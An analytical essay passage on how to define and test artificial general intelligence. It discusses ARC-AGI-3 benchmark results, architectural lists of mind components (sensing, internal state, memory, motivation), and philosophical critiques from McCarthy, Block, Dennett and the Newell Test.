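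The design corresponds roughly to Chollet's three terms. To limit the role of priors, the games draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The number of actions a player takes measures experience. To make generalisation difficult, the designers made the 110 private games differ from the 25 public ones. They also checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would suggest that the games were too similar.

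ARC Prize tested the games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but this does not mean that a typical person can, because a game could qualify even if eight of the ten people failed to finish it. Six or more did finish many of the games.

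The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the number of actions the AI took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The baseline comes only from people who completed the level. Later levels, which combine several ideas, count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with preserved reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only what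 the model writes in its notes. With preserved reasoning, Astra scored above 96% even at the lowest reasoning effort setting.

In one set of runs with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Its staff found that Astra often reduced a game to a compact set of symbols and rules and used them to plan its moves.

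Other companies soon caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not specify the harness for each score, but GPT-6's entry of 99.95% matches its result with preserved reasoning, so the newer scores are probably comparable with that one. However, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored less than 3% on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 89% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of static puzzles.

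These results are strong evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar games quickly. They also count against Bennett's 2025 prediction that large models like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty, although he put models that reason in steps, such as OpenAI's o3, in a separate category. The results are weaker evidence about efficiency in a wider sense, because ARC Prize counts moves but not computation. Astra's run with preserved reasoning cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

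The action count also leaves out most of what a model learned before the test. ARC Prize suspects that such learning affected results on its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the standard colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt included neither the code nor the test's name. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that it has little left to learn during the test. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make this harder, but a low action count alone cannot show whether a model learned quickly or had already been prepared by its training.

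Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. ARC Prize intended the games to be hard because of the reasoning they require. It found that a model that scored zero on one game could score 97.1% with a specially built harness, which suggests that the model could perceive the grid well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, some early low scores reflected trouble reading grids of numbers, and some later gains reflect better perception.

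ARC Prize warned from the start that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it did not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, so success there is something like a necessary condition. Astra's 62.7% does not meet that condition, but many people might not meet it either, because a game could enter the test after only two of ten players had finished it.

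### Which things should it be able to learn?

A definition based on learning has an advantage over a list of skills when jobs change. A collection of specialised programs that passed every exam in Nilsson's employment test might still be useless for a job invented the next year, but a system that learns as well as people do could train for it.

The ability to learn efficiently matters less to someone who needs a particular job done now. A hospital choosing a translation system needs accurate translations and has little reason to prefer a system that learned the language from fewer examples.

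A definition based on learning still requires a choice of tasks. In universal intelligence, the choice of reference machine determines how much each environment counts. Chollet's full formula requires a set of tasks, which he calls the scope, and a judgement about how much success at each is worth. ARC-AGI-3 covers learning that takes a person a few minutes, whereas the foundation's definition of AGI includes any skill a human can acquire, even those that take years.

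This choice is hard to avoid for a mathematical reason. According to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Their answer is correct, but it means that an agent counts as a better learner only relative to a view of which environments matter most. ARC Prize chose short puzzle games, and a test based on nursing or carpentry could rank the same systems differently.

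## Which parts have been said to make a mind general?

A definition based on learning does not specify which internal parts a system needs in order to learn. Engineers and cognitive scientists have tried to identify them in architectural lists, which name the parts of a mind and often specify how they connect. Sensing, an internal state, memory and motivation recur in these lists.

### Albus's four elements

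The engineer James Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, wanted one theory for both animals and machines. He worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on control systems for equipment such as factory robots and undersea vehicles. He defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, meaning in a way that makes success more likely. The definition covers everything from a thermostat to Einstein. Albus held that intelligence has four elements:

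- *Sensory processing* compares what the sensors detect with what the system expected.
- *World modelling* maintains the system's best estimate of the state of the world and predicts what will happen next.
- *Value judgment* estimates costs, risks and benefits, and how much each thing matters.
- *Behaviour generation* proposes plans, selects the one with the best rating and carries it out.

Albus stressed that these elements produce intelligence only when they constantly exchange information. In a household robot built to his design, for example, they would keep exchanging information while the robot opened the fridge to make tea.

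1. The world model predicts a half-full carton of milk and passes this prediction to sensory processing.
2. The carton is much lighter than predicted, so sensory processing updates the world model: the milk has run out.
3. Sensory processing also passes the finding to value judgment. The family eats cereal every morning, so value judgment rates the problem as important, and the world model stores the rating.
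4. Behaviour generation proposes going to the shop now, going tomorrow or doing nothing.
5. The world model predicts that the shop will be shut tonight, that tomorrow's errands will pass it, and that doing nothing will leave the family without milk.
6. Value judgment rates these outcomes, and behaviour generation chooses tomorrow.
7. The next day, behaviour generation divides the job into smaller ones, such as finding the right shelf and gripping a carton. If the shelf is empty, it makes a new plan.

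Without value judgment, the robot would know there was no milk but have no reason to do anything about it. Without a world model, it would lose track of the problem as soon as it closed the fridge.

Albus repeated the four elements at each level of a hierarchy. Each level plans about ten times further ahead than the one below it, and in less detail. The seven levels in his example plan over periods ranging from three milliseconds, fast enough for a human reflex, to one day. The top level would handle a plan to buy milk tomorrow, and a level near the bottom would handle the grip on the carton. The levels are necessary because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion different ten-step plans, so no planner could work out a whole day one finger movement at a time. The one-day limit was arbitrary, and Albus noted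 that designers could add levels for longer plans.

### Other lists

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described a prototype that his company was building. He wrote the piece as a chapter for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were then calling "Real AI". For Voss, general intelligence is the ability, in principle, to learn anything. It requires senses, a coherent way to store knowledge, and a means of acting that can itself adapt. He also listed five basic abilities:

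- remembering and recognising patterns
- relating patterns to each other
- learning and performing actions
- using feedback from a system of goals
- adjusting its own settings, such as how fast it learns

Voss believed that language, logic and abstract thought need no further basic functions, though he admitted that this was controversial.

The Common Model of Cognition summarises what researchers had come to agree on after about four decades of building computer models of the mind. Its main parts are perception, action, a working memory for the current situation, and separate long-term memories for facts and skills. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) suggests placing descriptions of the system's own abilities and processes in working memory, where the system could reason about them as it does about anything else.

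LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. An actor suggests actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores how much "discomfort" each result would bring. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. This loop closely resembles Albus's, but LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, wanted neural networks to learn most of it. He also wanted every module to be *differentiable*, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. The system can then gradually improve a plan as well as choose between finished ones.

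In *The Tong Test*, named after the Chinese word for "general", Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) ask for five features: an unlimited range of tasks, the ability to generate tasks for oneself, values aligned with those of humans, an understanding of causes, and a body. They justify the first by arguing that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, it is hard to see why 101 would be enough. Their platform would therefore generate new scenes in a simulated world, and rate a system on its values and on five areas of ability, such as vision and motor skills. If a system lacked one of these abilities, the platform would supply a substitute from its own software. More systems could then be tested, but their results would partly reflect the substitute.

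| | Sensing | Internal state | Memory | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albus | Sensors of any kind | World model | Stored in the world model | Value judgment |
| Voss | Real or virtual senses | Active patterns in a network | The same network, changed by experience | Feedback from a goal system |
| Laird and colleagues | Perception | Working memory | Separate stores for facts and skills | No separate part |
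| LeCun | Perception module | World model | Short-term memory, plus modules that learn | Fixed drives and a learned critic |
| Peng and colleagues | Real or virtual body | Understanding of causes | Learning, as one tested ability | Values that generate tasks |

### Sensing

Sensing gives a system current information about its surroundings. General knowledge does not include facts such as how much a particular carton weighs tonight, and designers cannot enter such facts in advance for situations they have not foreseen. This is a strong argument that a general system needs some source of current information, but it does not show which source.

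Voss thought that developers could build a general intelligence with very limited senses. He pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was severely paralysed, were both highly intelligent. Keller still had her sense of touch, so her example shows that sight and hearing are not essential, but not that a mind could do without any senses. Voss's own design accepted input from databases, the internet or a keyboard. By that standard, a text-only language model has a kind of sense, although Voss also wanted a system to control what it examines and in how much detail.

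Peng and colleagues require AGI to have a body, though it may be virtual. One of their reasons is that AGI should serve people and must therefore take part in human life. That is a reason to give a household assistant a body, but it does not show that a mind without one is less general. Their better argument is that understanding causes may require exploration. They cite experiments in which language models struggled with causal reasoning tasks from child psychology, and suggest that text alone may not teach this ability. Models have since worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying actions and observing the results. Those games involve no physical body, though controlling a figure on a screen could be called virtual embodiment.

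### Internal state

A system's internal state is the information it holds that affects how it responds to the next input. A closed fridge looks the same whether or not there is milk inside, so a system that responded only to what it could see would behave the same way in both cases. Most situations have hidden features like this, which is a good reason to think a general system needs an internal state.

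One proposed requirement for a general mind is a model it can use to try out actions before taking them. LeCun gives the example of driving too fast round a bend. People can predict the skid from their knowledge of physics, while a machine without such knowledge might need thousands of trials to learn to slow down. O'Reilly's *In search of a model for modeling intelligence* goes further and proposes that all intelligence derives from models of the world. It counts even a single-celled organism that follows a chemical trail to food as acting on a very simple model. Defining "model" this broadly makes the claim easier to defend, but the claim then excludes very little.

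The proposals also differ over how a mind organises this knowledge. Albus puts a world model at every level of his hierarchy. LeCun suggests a single world model that the configurator adapts to each task, so that what the system learns in one task can help with another. The Common Model has no separate planning module and relies instead on many short steps of thought that use working memory. Behaviour alone may not reveal which arrangement a system has. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* describes two hypothetical systems that do equally well on a planning task, one by comparing possible futures and the other by using learned statistical patterns. The advantages of looking ahead therefore do not show that a mind needs a separate part for it.

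### Memory

In these lists, "memory" covers several things. *Working memory* holds what the system is using at the moment, such as the price of one carton of milk while it looks at another. *Episodic memory* records particular events, such as finding the empty carton last night. *Lasting change* alters the system itself. A robot that has run out of milk on several Sundays might start buying more on Saturdays, even if it keeps no record of any particular Sunday.

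A system needs working memory to combine two pieces of information that arrive at different times. It needs a longer-lasting record, episodic or otherwise, to finish a job it cannot complete in one go, such as buying milk the next day. The case for lasting change is that some skills take years to acquire, and someone who started again every morning would never acquire them. Lasting change also lets a system reuse an answer it worked out slowly, without repeating the work.

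Albus denied that intelligence requires learning. He thought learning makes a system more intelligent, but that many animals behave intelligently by instinct alone. This is compatible with Voss's view that learning is central, because Albus was defining intelligence of every degree, including that of an insect, which may act intelligently without being able to learn a new trade.

LeCun's "short-term" memory module contributes to lasting change. The critic, a part of the cost module that predicts future discomfort, learns by retrieving past states from memory along with the costs that followed. LeCun conceded that the precise design of this memory was still "somewhat fuzzy". Voss put more emphasis on forgetting, and his prototype merged nearly identical patterns and deleted unimportant ones.

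*autonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects memory to both sensing and motivation. It predicts that any AGI will operate through months or years of input comparable to continuous video, and will recall specific experiences from long ago when they become relevant. Under this proposal, a large archive would not be enough, because the system should also keep or forget information in a way that serves its goals.

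A language model with fixed weights can use the text of the current conversation as something like working memory, but the conversation does not permanently change the model. Whether the model meets a checklist's "memory" requirement therefore depends on which kind of memory the checklist includes.

### Motivation

In these proposals, motivation ranks possible outcomes and gets a system to start doing something without being told. The argument for ranking is strong, because any system that chooses between actions needs some basis for the choice, even if a person has set the goal. For example, a system can rank buying milk tomorrow above breaking into the shop tonight only if it gives some weight to cost, risk and other people's property.

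In Albus's theory, the ultimate goal always comes from outside, from designers for machines and from natural selection for animals. LeCun would have designers build in basic drives that the system could not change by learning. These might include keeping its energy supply full, seeking new experiences and feeling good when nearby people are happy. The critic would learn to predict how well a situation will satisfy these drives. LeCun wanted to limit how far the configurator could adjust the drives, partly because they might include safety guardrails. The original Common Model had no comparable part, but Rosenbloom and Laird, in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, argue that a complete model of a humanlike mind must include emotion as well as cognition.

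Peng and colleagues want a system to generate its own tasks. In their example, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table, and testers watch whether the system moves it without being told to. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University have built an agent along these lines, a simulated little girl called TongTong. According to ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, her own system of values gives her desires and goals, from which she generates plans. *TongSIM* (2025) describes a simulation platform for training and testing agents with bodies, on activities ranging from simple navigation to social life among several agents.

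The argument for self-generated tasks is that nobody can list in advance everything a household robot may face, such as a crying baby or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. The robot therefore needs broad, standing concerns from which it can work out what to do. But its owner could supply those concerns with an instruction as general as "look after the family". A system that moved the cup only when asked might fully understand the danger and lack only initiative. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from generality for a similar reason. The case for motivation as a way of ranking outcomes is therefore much stronger than the case for a system having goals of its own.

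### A plan, a hypothesis or a definition?

Voss observed that engineers found it easier to build planes than to reverse-engineer birds. Flight also illustrates the different ways to read a list of parts. A drawing of a propeller plane is a plan for building something that flies. "Every animal that flies has wings" is a hypothesis. "To fly is to stay in the air by flapping wings" is a poor definition because it excludes planes.

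If the list of parts is a plan, it fails when engineers follow it and the machine does not work. If it is a hypothesis about general minds, it is refuted when someone finds a general mind that lacks a listed part. If it is a definition, no such finding could refute it, because a system without the part would not count as general, however much it could do.

LeCun offered a plan in a paper he described as a vision of a path towards machines that learn more like animals and people. He saw parallels between his modules and parts of the brain, but he did not specifically design the architecture as a model of human intelligence. If another design worked better, his plan would be less useful, but he could still call that design intelligent.

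The Common Model is a hypothesis about human-like minds, and researchers have compared it with data from brain scans. Albus's list is also a hypothesis. He called it a "theorem", but he used that word for statements he thought were provable, and he acknowledged that he had proved few of them. His definition of intelligence concerns successful action and does not mention the four elements. Voss likewise defined general intelligence by the ability to learn and offered his list as a building plan, though he also hypothesized that any implementation of AGI would generally need the same features in some form.

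Peng and colleagues come closer to a definition, because they present their five features as the defining ones and use them to argue that the language models of the time were not AGI. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* is a clearer case, because it requires six components. Others have been more cautious about the Tong test. *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) supports the test's direction but describes it as more a set of features than an operational test. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Goertzel approves of standard environments as tools for researchers, but not as definitive measures, because he says general intelligence has no definition as precise as that of temperature.

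The LessWrong post about autonomy also comes close to a definition, because its requirements apply to any AGI. It covers sensory input, memory and goals, all of which imply an internal state. But the post describes what an AGI should be able to do without specifying the parts that would do it, and its author was still trying out the concept.

One can also derive requirements from the idea of generality. People can think about almost any subject, including their own thinking, so a fully general system should be able to reflect on itself. Some subjects will be missing from its training, so it must keep learning, and to find new information it will need at least some freedom to decide where to look. This argument supports a definition better than a survey of brains or existing machines would, because it starts from what "general" means. However, the requirements it produces are also abilities,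 which different internal parts might provide.

Anyone who defines AGI by its parts has to show that every general system needs them. The O'Reilly article distinguishes the claim that world models are necessary from two weaker ones: that they are very helpful, and that they are one of many paths to intelligence. Its author leans towards the stronger versions but regards the question as open.

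## Are lists of parts precise enough to test?

A definition that lists parts is usable only if people can tell whether a system has them. Critics of architectural lists doubt that people can, for several reasons. A list that only names sensing, internal state, memory and motivation is the easiest to criticize. Albus and LeCun also described what each part does and how the parts connect, so some of the criticism does not apply to their proposals.

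### A thermostat with all four parts

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", discussed a simple thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). If it is set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating off at 21, switches it on at 19, and leaves it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 19 or 21, so the system has an internal state that carries information from the past. It also has a sensor, and its set point works as a very simple motivation. If it also had a chip that recorded the temperature every hour, it would have a memory too, and would count as an AGI under a definition that only lists these parts.

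Critics don't need to offer a better definition, though a defender might object that they have none. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a definition of life that accidentally counts paper clips as alive. Anyone could reject it for that reason alone, without knowing what life is.

McCarthy thought people could legitimately ascribe three beliefs to the thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK), though he admitted that he said so partly to provoke. He added that the thermostat had no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes John Searle's mocking response to the idea that a thermostat has beliefs: "I admire McCarthy's courage." The objection to the checklist, which McCarthy was not making, doesn't depend on who was right about that, because the thermostat plainly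 has the sensor, the state, the log and the set point.

A better defence is that the log isn't really a memory, because nothing in the thermostat uses it. This defence requires the parts to work together, which a bare list does not. A camera, a hard disk and a timer would satisfy the list if they sat in the same box with no wires between them. Albus, however, explicitly required his elements to exchange information, and Luc Beaudoin's *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* defines an architecture by how its mechanisms are organised and interact. The complaint that nothing connects the parts therefore doesn't apply to these proposals.

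But requiring the parts to work together does not exclude every thermostat. A slightly better thermostat could use its log to learn how long the house takes to warm up, and start the boiler early enough to reach 20 degrees by breakfast. Its sensor, state, memory and set point would all work together, but it could still only heat a house.

### How much memory, and sensing of what?

The obvious remedy is to add thresholds. The LessWrong post *autonomy* set a rough one, months or years of input comparable to continuous video, but an exact figure is harder to justify. Any modern phone would meet a requirement of one gigabyte of memory, and a data centre that only stored old receipts would meet one a thousand times larger. A sensible threshold would be the amount a system needs to do something important, such as finish a job it began last week. Since that ability is the reason for the threshold,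 a tester could test the ability directly.

Some vagueness is harmless. McCarthy wanted his criteria for belief to remain "rather vague" because people apply the word to a family of cases. He thought vagueness would be bad if the criteria let people ascribe widely different beliefs to the same machine. That standard is useful, and "memory" meets it poorly, since two careful people could agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether it has a memory.

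### A person who cannot form new memories

A part may also be easy to identify but not necessary. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation, do crosswords and score above average on intelligence tests. If he had general intelligence, then general intelligence does not require the ability to form such memories.

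A defender of the list can point out that Molaison still had other kinds of memory. He remembered much of his life before the operation, and he could keep a sentence in mind long enough to answer it. He also learned to trace a star while looking in a mirror, improving over several days without remembering that he had practised. So his case refutes only a list that requires new lasting memories of facts or events. It doesn't show that a mind could be general without any memory, and it doesn't refute a list that just says "memory", because such a list doesn't specify which kind is required.

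Someone who prefers to define general intelligence by learning could instead deny that Molaison was still fully general after the operation, since he could not have trained for a new profession. This is consistent, but whether he counts as general then depends on a prior view of what "general" means, which the list of parts does not supply.

### The same behaviour from different insides

Even if a list specified the right parts in the right amounts, a tester who could only watch a system's behaviour might be unable to tell whether the system had them. Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test by looking up its answers.

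1. A large team of programmers lists every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, since people can type only so much in an hour.
2. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give the answers that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
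4. The judge types again. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine would give a sensible answer to anything the judge typed, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are excellent, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

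Nobody could build this machine. If the judge made 30 remarks, each chosen from just 1,000 possibilities, the machine would need about 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, stored replies, even with one reply for each sequence of remarks. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that converses well on any subject must therefore use a method that needs far less storage than looking up whole conversations. So in practice, behaviour is better evidence of a system's internal workings than Block's example suggests, though it does not show which method the system uses.

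Block's argument is the best reason to think that internal processing matters to intelligence, but it gives defenders of architectural lists less support than they need. Block claims only that some kinds of processing *cannot* produce intelligence, and denies that all intelligent beings must work in the same way. If people traded with Martians, read their journals and enjoyed their films, and then found that Martian minds had a quite different design, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. A list of required parts could lead to that mistake. Block also says little about what his machine lacks, beyond a "richness" that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. On a loose reading, the machine even has several of the listed parts: a keyboard for input, a huge store, and a record of the conversation so far.

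Engineers can sometimes test for hidden parts by opening the machine. McCarthy thought ascribing mental qualities was most straightforward for machines of known structure. If someone built LeCun's design, an engineer could disconnect the world model and see what the system could no longer do. A large neural network may have no separate component to disconnect, so researchers would first have to decide which patterns among its numbers counted as a world model. The list includes no rule for this.

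### Does a prompted model have goals?

Motivation is the hardest item to test. If a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight to Boston, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices and try another website when the first one fails. It acts as though it wants to find a cheap flight, but the user supplied the goal.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes several ways to predict behaviour. One uses physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Another relies on design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it has springs or a battery. In a third, the *intentional stance*, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight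 if doing so would lose its rook, because it "wants" to keep the rook. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer, so he would not look for a goal inside the machine.

In Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), a thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, on this view, any object qualifies if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett later applies the method to clams and thermostats, and reports an electrician's explanation that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to the ground. If he is right, a checklist does not add a separate component by requiring motivation, and very simple machines can meet the requirement. Bennett's view is similarly permissive because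 he treats a system's purpose as what it does, so even having a body implies some goals.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition". A hungry animal responds to different sights and smells by looking for food in many different ways. No single chemical mechanism covers all of these actions and nothing else, but the goal of getting food unifies them. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so a goal adds nothing to the explanation. The flight-booking agent probably satisfies the condition, since searching, comparing and changing websites have little in common apart from their purpose.

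Beaudoin also asks that a system generate, revise and abandon its own top-level goals, which come from its own motives. He distinguishes these from derived goals, which serve some other goal. Packing a bag to visit a friend is a derived goal. He says current models can derive such goals from a prompt, but that this is different from managing top-level goals of their own. His example of a system that could is a household robot that stops vacuuming to call for medical help because its owner has collapsed.

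| What "motivation" requires | Thermostat | Agent told to book a flight | Beaudoin's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribing goals helps people predict it (Dennett) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A goal unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains (*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*) | No | Probably | Probably |
| It generates its own top-level goals (Beaudoin) | No | No | Yes |

Whether an agent has motivation therefore depends on the reading. Beaudoin's reading is also hard to apply by observing behavior. If the robot's maker had given it a standing instruction to keep its owner safe, calling for help would be a derived goal, but the robot would behave the same way.

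Waiting for a prompt seems a poor reason to deny that an AI is general. An engineer could end the waiting with a timer that prompts the model every minute to check whether anything needs doing, and it would be odd if a timer could turn a narrow system into a general one. Still, some people think that an AI that waits for a prompt cannot be general at all. One reader of the ability list that Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025 wanted to add self-direction to it, arguing that an adult who could not start or stop an action without outside input would count as seriously disabled.

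The reader could reply that the timer's prompt still supplies the goal. The objection is then about where goals come from rather than about waiting, and McCarthy gives a reason to doubt it. He expected a Martian or a machine to need intellectual structures like ours to solve problems like ours, but he thought much of human motivation was accidental. For example, he believed intelligent behaviour would not require love or hate.

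### Replacing a part with an ability

One way to make the list more precise is to replace each part with something a tester can observe. For example, "memory" could become "recalls a taught fact after 24 hours". The tester might teach the system ten invented facts, such as the date of a fictional family's boiler repair, ask about them in a new conversation the next day, and require eight correct answers.

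This test is much more precise. The thermostat fails, because nobody can teach it the date of a boiler repair. The delay and pass mark are explicit, and the tester does not need to look inside the machine. However, the added precision makes the problem of necessity worse. Molaison would almost certainly fail this test, whereas one could argue that he had enough "memory" when the word was left undefined. A simple database would pass, so the other items on the list would have to exclude narrow systems.

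The repaired item also belongs to a different kind of definition, because it accepts any mechanism that produces the right answers, whether that is a change in the model's weights, a file of notes or a much larger version of Block's table. Repairing every item this way would turn the architectural list into an ability list, which again defines AGI by performance. *A Bad Definition of AGI* describes the 2025 ability list as a test on which a score of 100% means that a system is an AGI.

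A 2022 attempt to standardise definitions of AGI produced 18, and none of them mentioned an internal part either. A LessWrong contributor had noticed that two people could expect the same developments over the next few years and still disagree about when AGI would arrive, because they meant different things by it. The contributor called for a standard set of testable definitions, each with its own label. "Nano AGI" had to do better than chance on a multiple-choice test for which it had no specific training, "Truck AGI" had to drive a lorry across America, and "Lawyer AGI" had to beat a human lawyer in court. "Impossible AGI" was for people who would never accept that any machine qualified.

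Readers liked the project but disputed many details. One warned that new definitions tend to add to the existing ones instead of replacing them, and that several of the 18 were nearly duplicates or not ready to use. A forecaster whose criteria were on the list replied that those criteria were already out of date and supplied a longer version. Even the definition that required replacing more than half of all human jobs was ambiguous. One reader thought he could do more than half of them after about three weeks of training, if he understood every language. Another replied that this might be true if one counted workers, but probably not types of job. Testable wording made the definitions less vague, but people still had to choose what to count.

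To avoid this change into a performance definition, a defender of parts could define each part by its role inside the system. Memory could be whatever keeps information and later supplies it to planning and learning. To check for it, a tester could, for example, delete one stored fact and see whether the system's plans changed accordingly. Block's machine would fail because it does no planning for a memory to supply. This middle position allows many mechanisms but does not accept every system that gives the right answers.

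Another option is to test mainly for performance and inspect the system's internals only to rule out cheating, such as looking up answers or copying someone else's. This fits Block's argument better than a list of required parts does, and developers already do something similar when they keep test questions out of the training data.

Either approach can make a definition testable without reducing it entirely to performance, but neither explains why a part should be required. The usual reason is that a system without the part couldn't do some task, but that doesn't justify excluding a system that can do the task without it.

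### The Newell Test

Cognitive scientists have tried to grade theories of the mind against a checklist. Allen Newell, who helped found AI, thought his colleagues spent too much time on narrow questions, and he twice published a list of criteria for a complete theory of the human mind. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced these to twelve, suggested how to judge each one, and called the result the Newell Test. The table is based on the summary in the University at Buffalo's *Anderson & Lebiere (2003) quotes* (2009).

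| Criterion | Question for the theory | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute anything, with human-like failures? | Mixed | Better |
| Real time | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does it cope as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
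| Coping with the unexpected | Can its agents manage in changing surroundings? | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Language | Could it take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Can it explain what consciousness does? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the main kinds of human learning? | Better | Better |
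| Development | Can it explain how abilities grow in children? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it fit what is known of evolution and other animals? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts match the brain's? | Best | Worse |

Connectionism explains the mind with networks of simple units that learn gradually by adjusting their connections. ACT-R, Anderson and Lebiere's own theory, combines such learning with explicit rules and stored facts. The grades do not show which theory is better, because Anderson and Lebiere ranked each theory's result on a criterion only against that theory's results on the other criteria. They thought it would be wrong to grade their own theory competitively against a rival. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so even a theory that met all twelve criteria perfectly would have received a "worst".

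Some criteria were much easier to judge than others. A theory that specifies how long each mental step takes predicts reaction times, which psychologists can measure. For learning, Anderson and Lebiere used an existing classification with five types, including memory for facts, memory for events, and skills. This is more specific than simply requiring "memory". But they called grading on evolution "deeply problematical" and acknowledged that several of their grades were largely subjective.

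ACT-R's grade for self-awareness shows how much can depend on the meaning of a word. In 2003 the grade was "worse". ACT-R already included the claim that people are potentially conscious of the contents of a set of temporary stores, such as the current goal and whatever they are looking at. By 2007 Anderson had decided that this is what consciousness is, and wrote that he was "willing to declare ACT-R conscious".

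Anderson and Lebiere also had to choose between requiring parts and requiring performance. Newell's original list required the mind to use symbols, by which he meant internal codes that give access to knowledge stored elsewhere. They thought this criterion was "impossibly loaded" and confused a mechanism with what it achieves. They replaced it with the ability to combine different pieces of knowledge, although they still expected symbols to be the mechanism behind that ability.

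The commentators' complaints resemble those about AGI checklists. One thought the exercise premature because nobody knows enough about language or learning to judge whether a theory has captured them. Another objected that the test had used an old-fashioned neural network, and that newer ones would have done better on four of the criteria. Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, argued that the list rewards a theory for covering many areas when it should penalise false predictions. He thought the list could still become the basis of a stricter test.

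Taatgen's suggestion would help architectural lists too, because a proposed architecture is easier to test if it rules something out. ACT-R, for instance, implies that a person cannot press a button within a tenth of a second of seeing a signal or, without special memory training, remember a long string of digits heard at one per second. If ordinary people could easily do these things, the theory would be wrong. A bare list of sensing, state, memory and motivation predicts no such failures.

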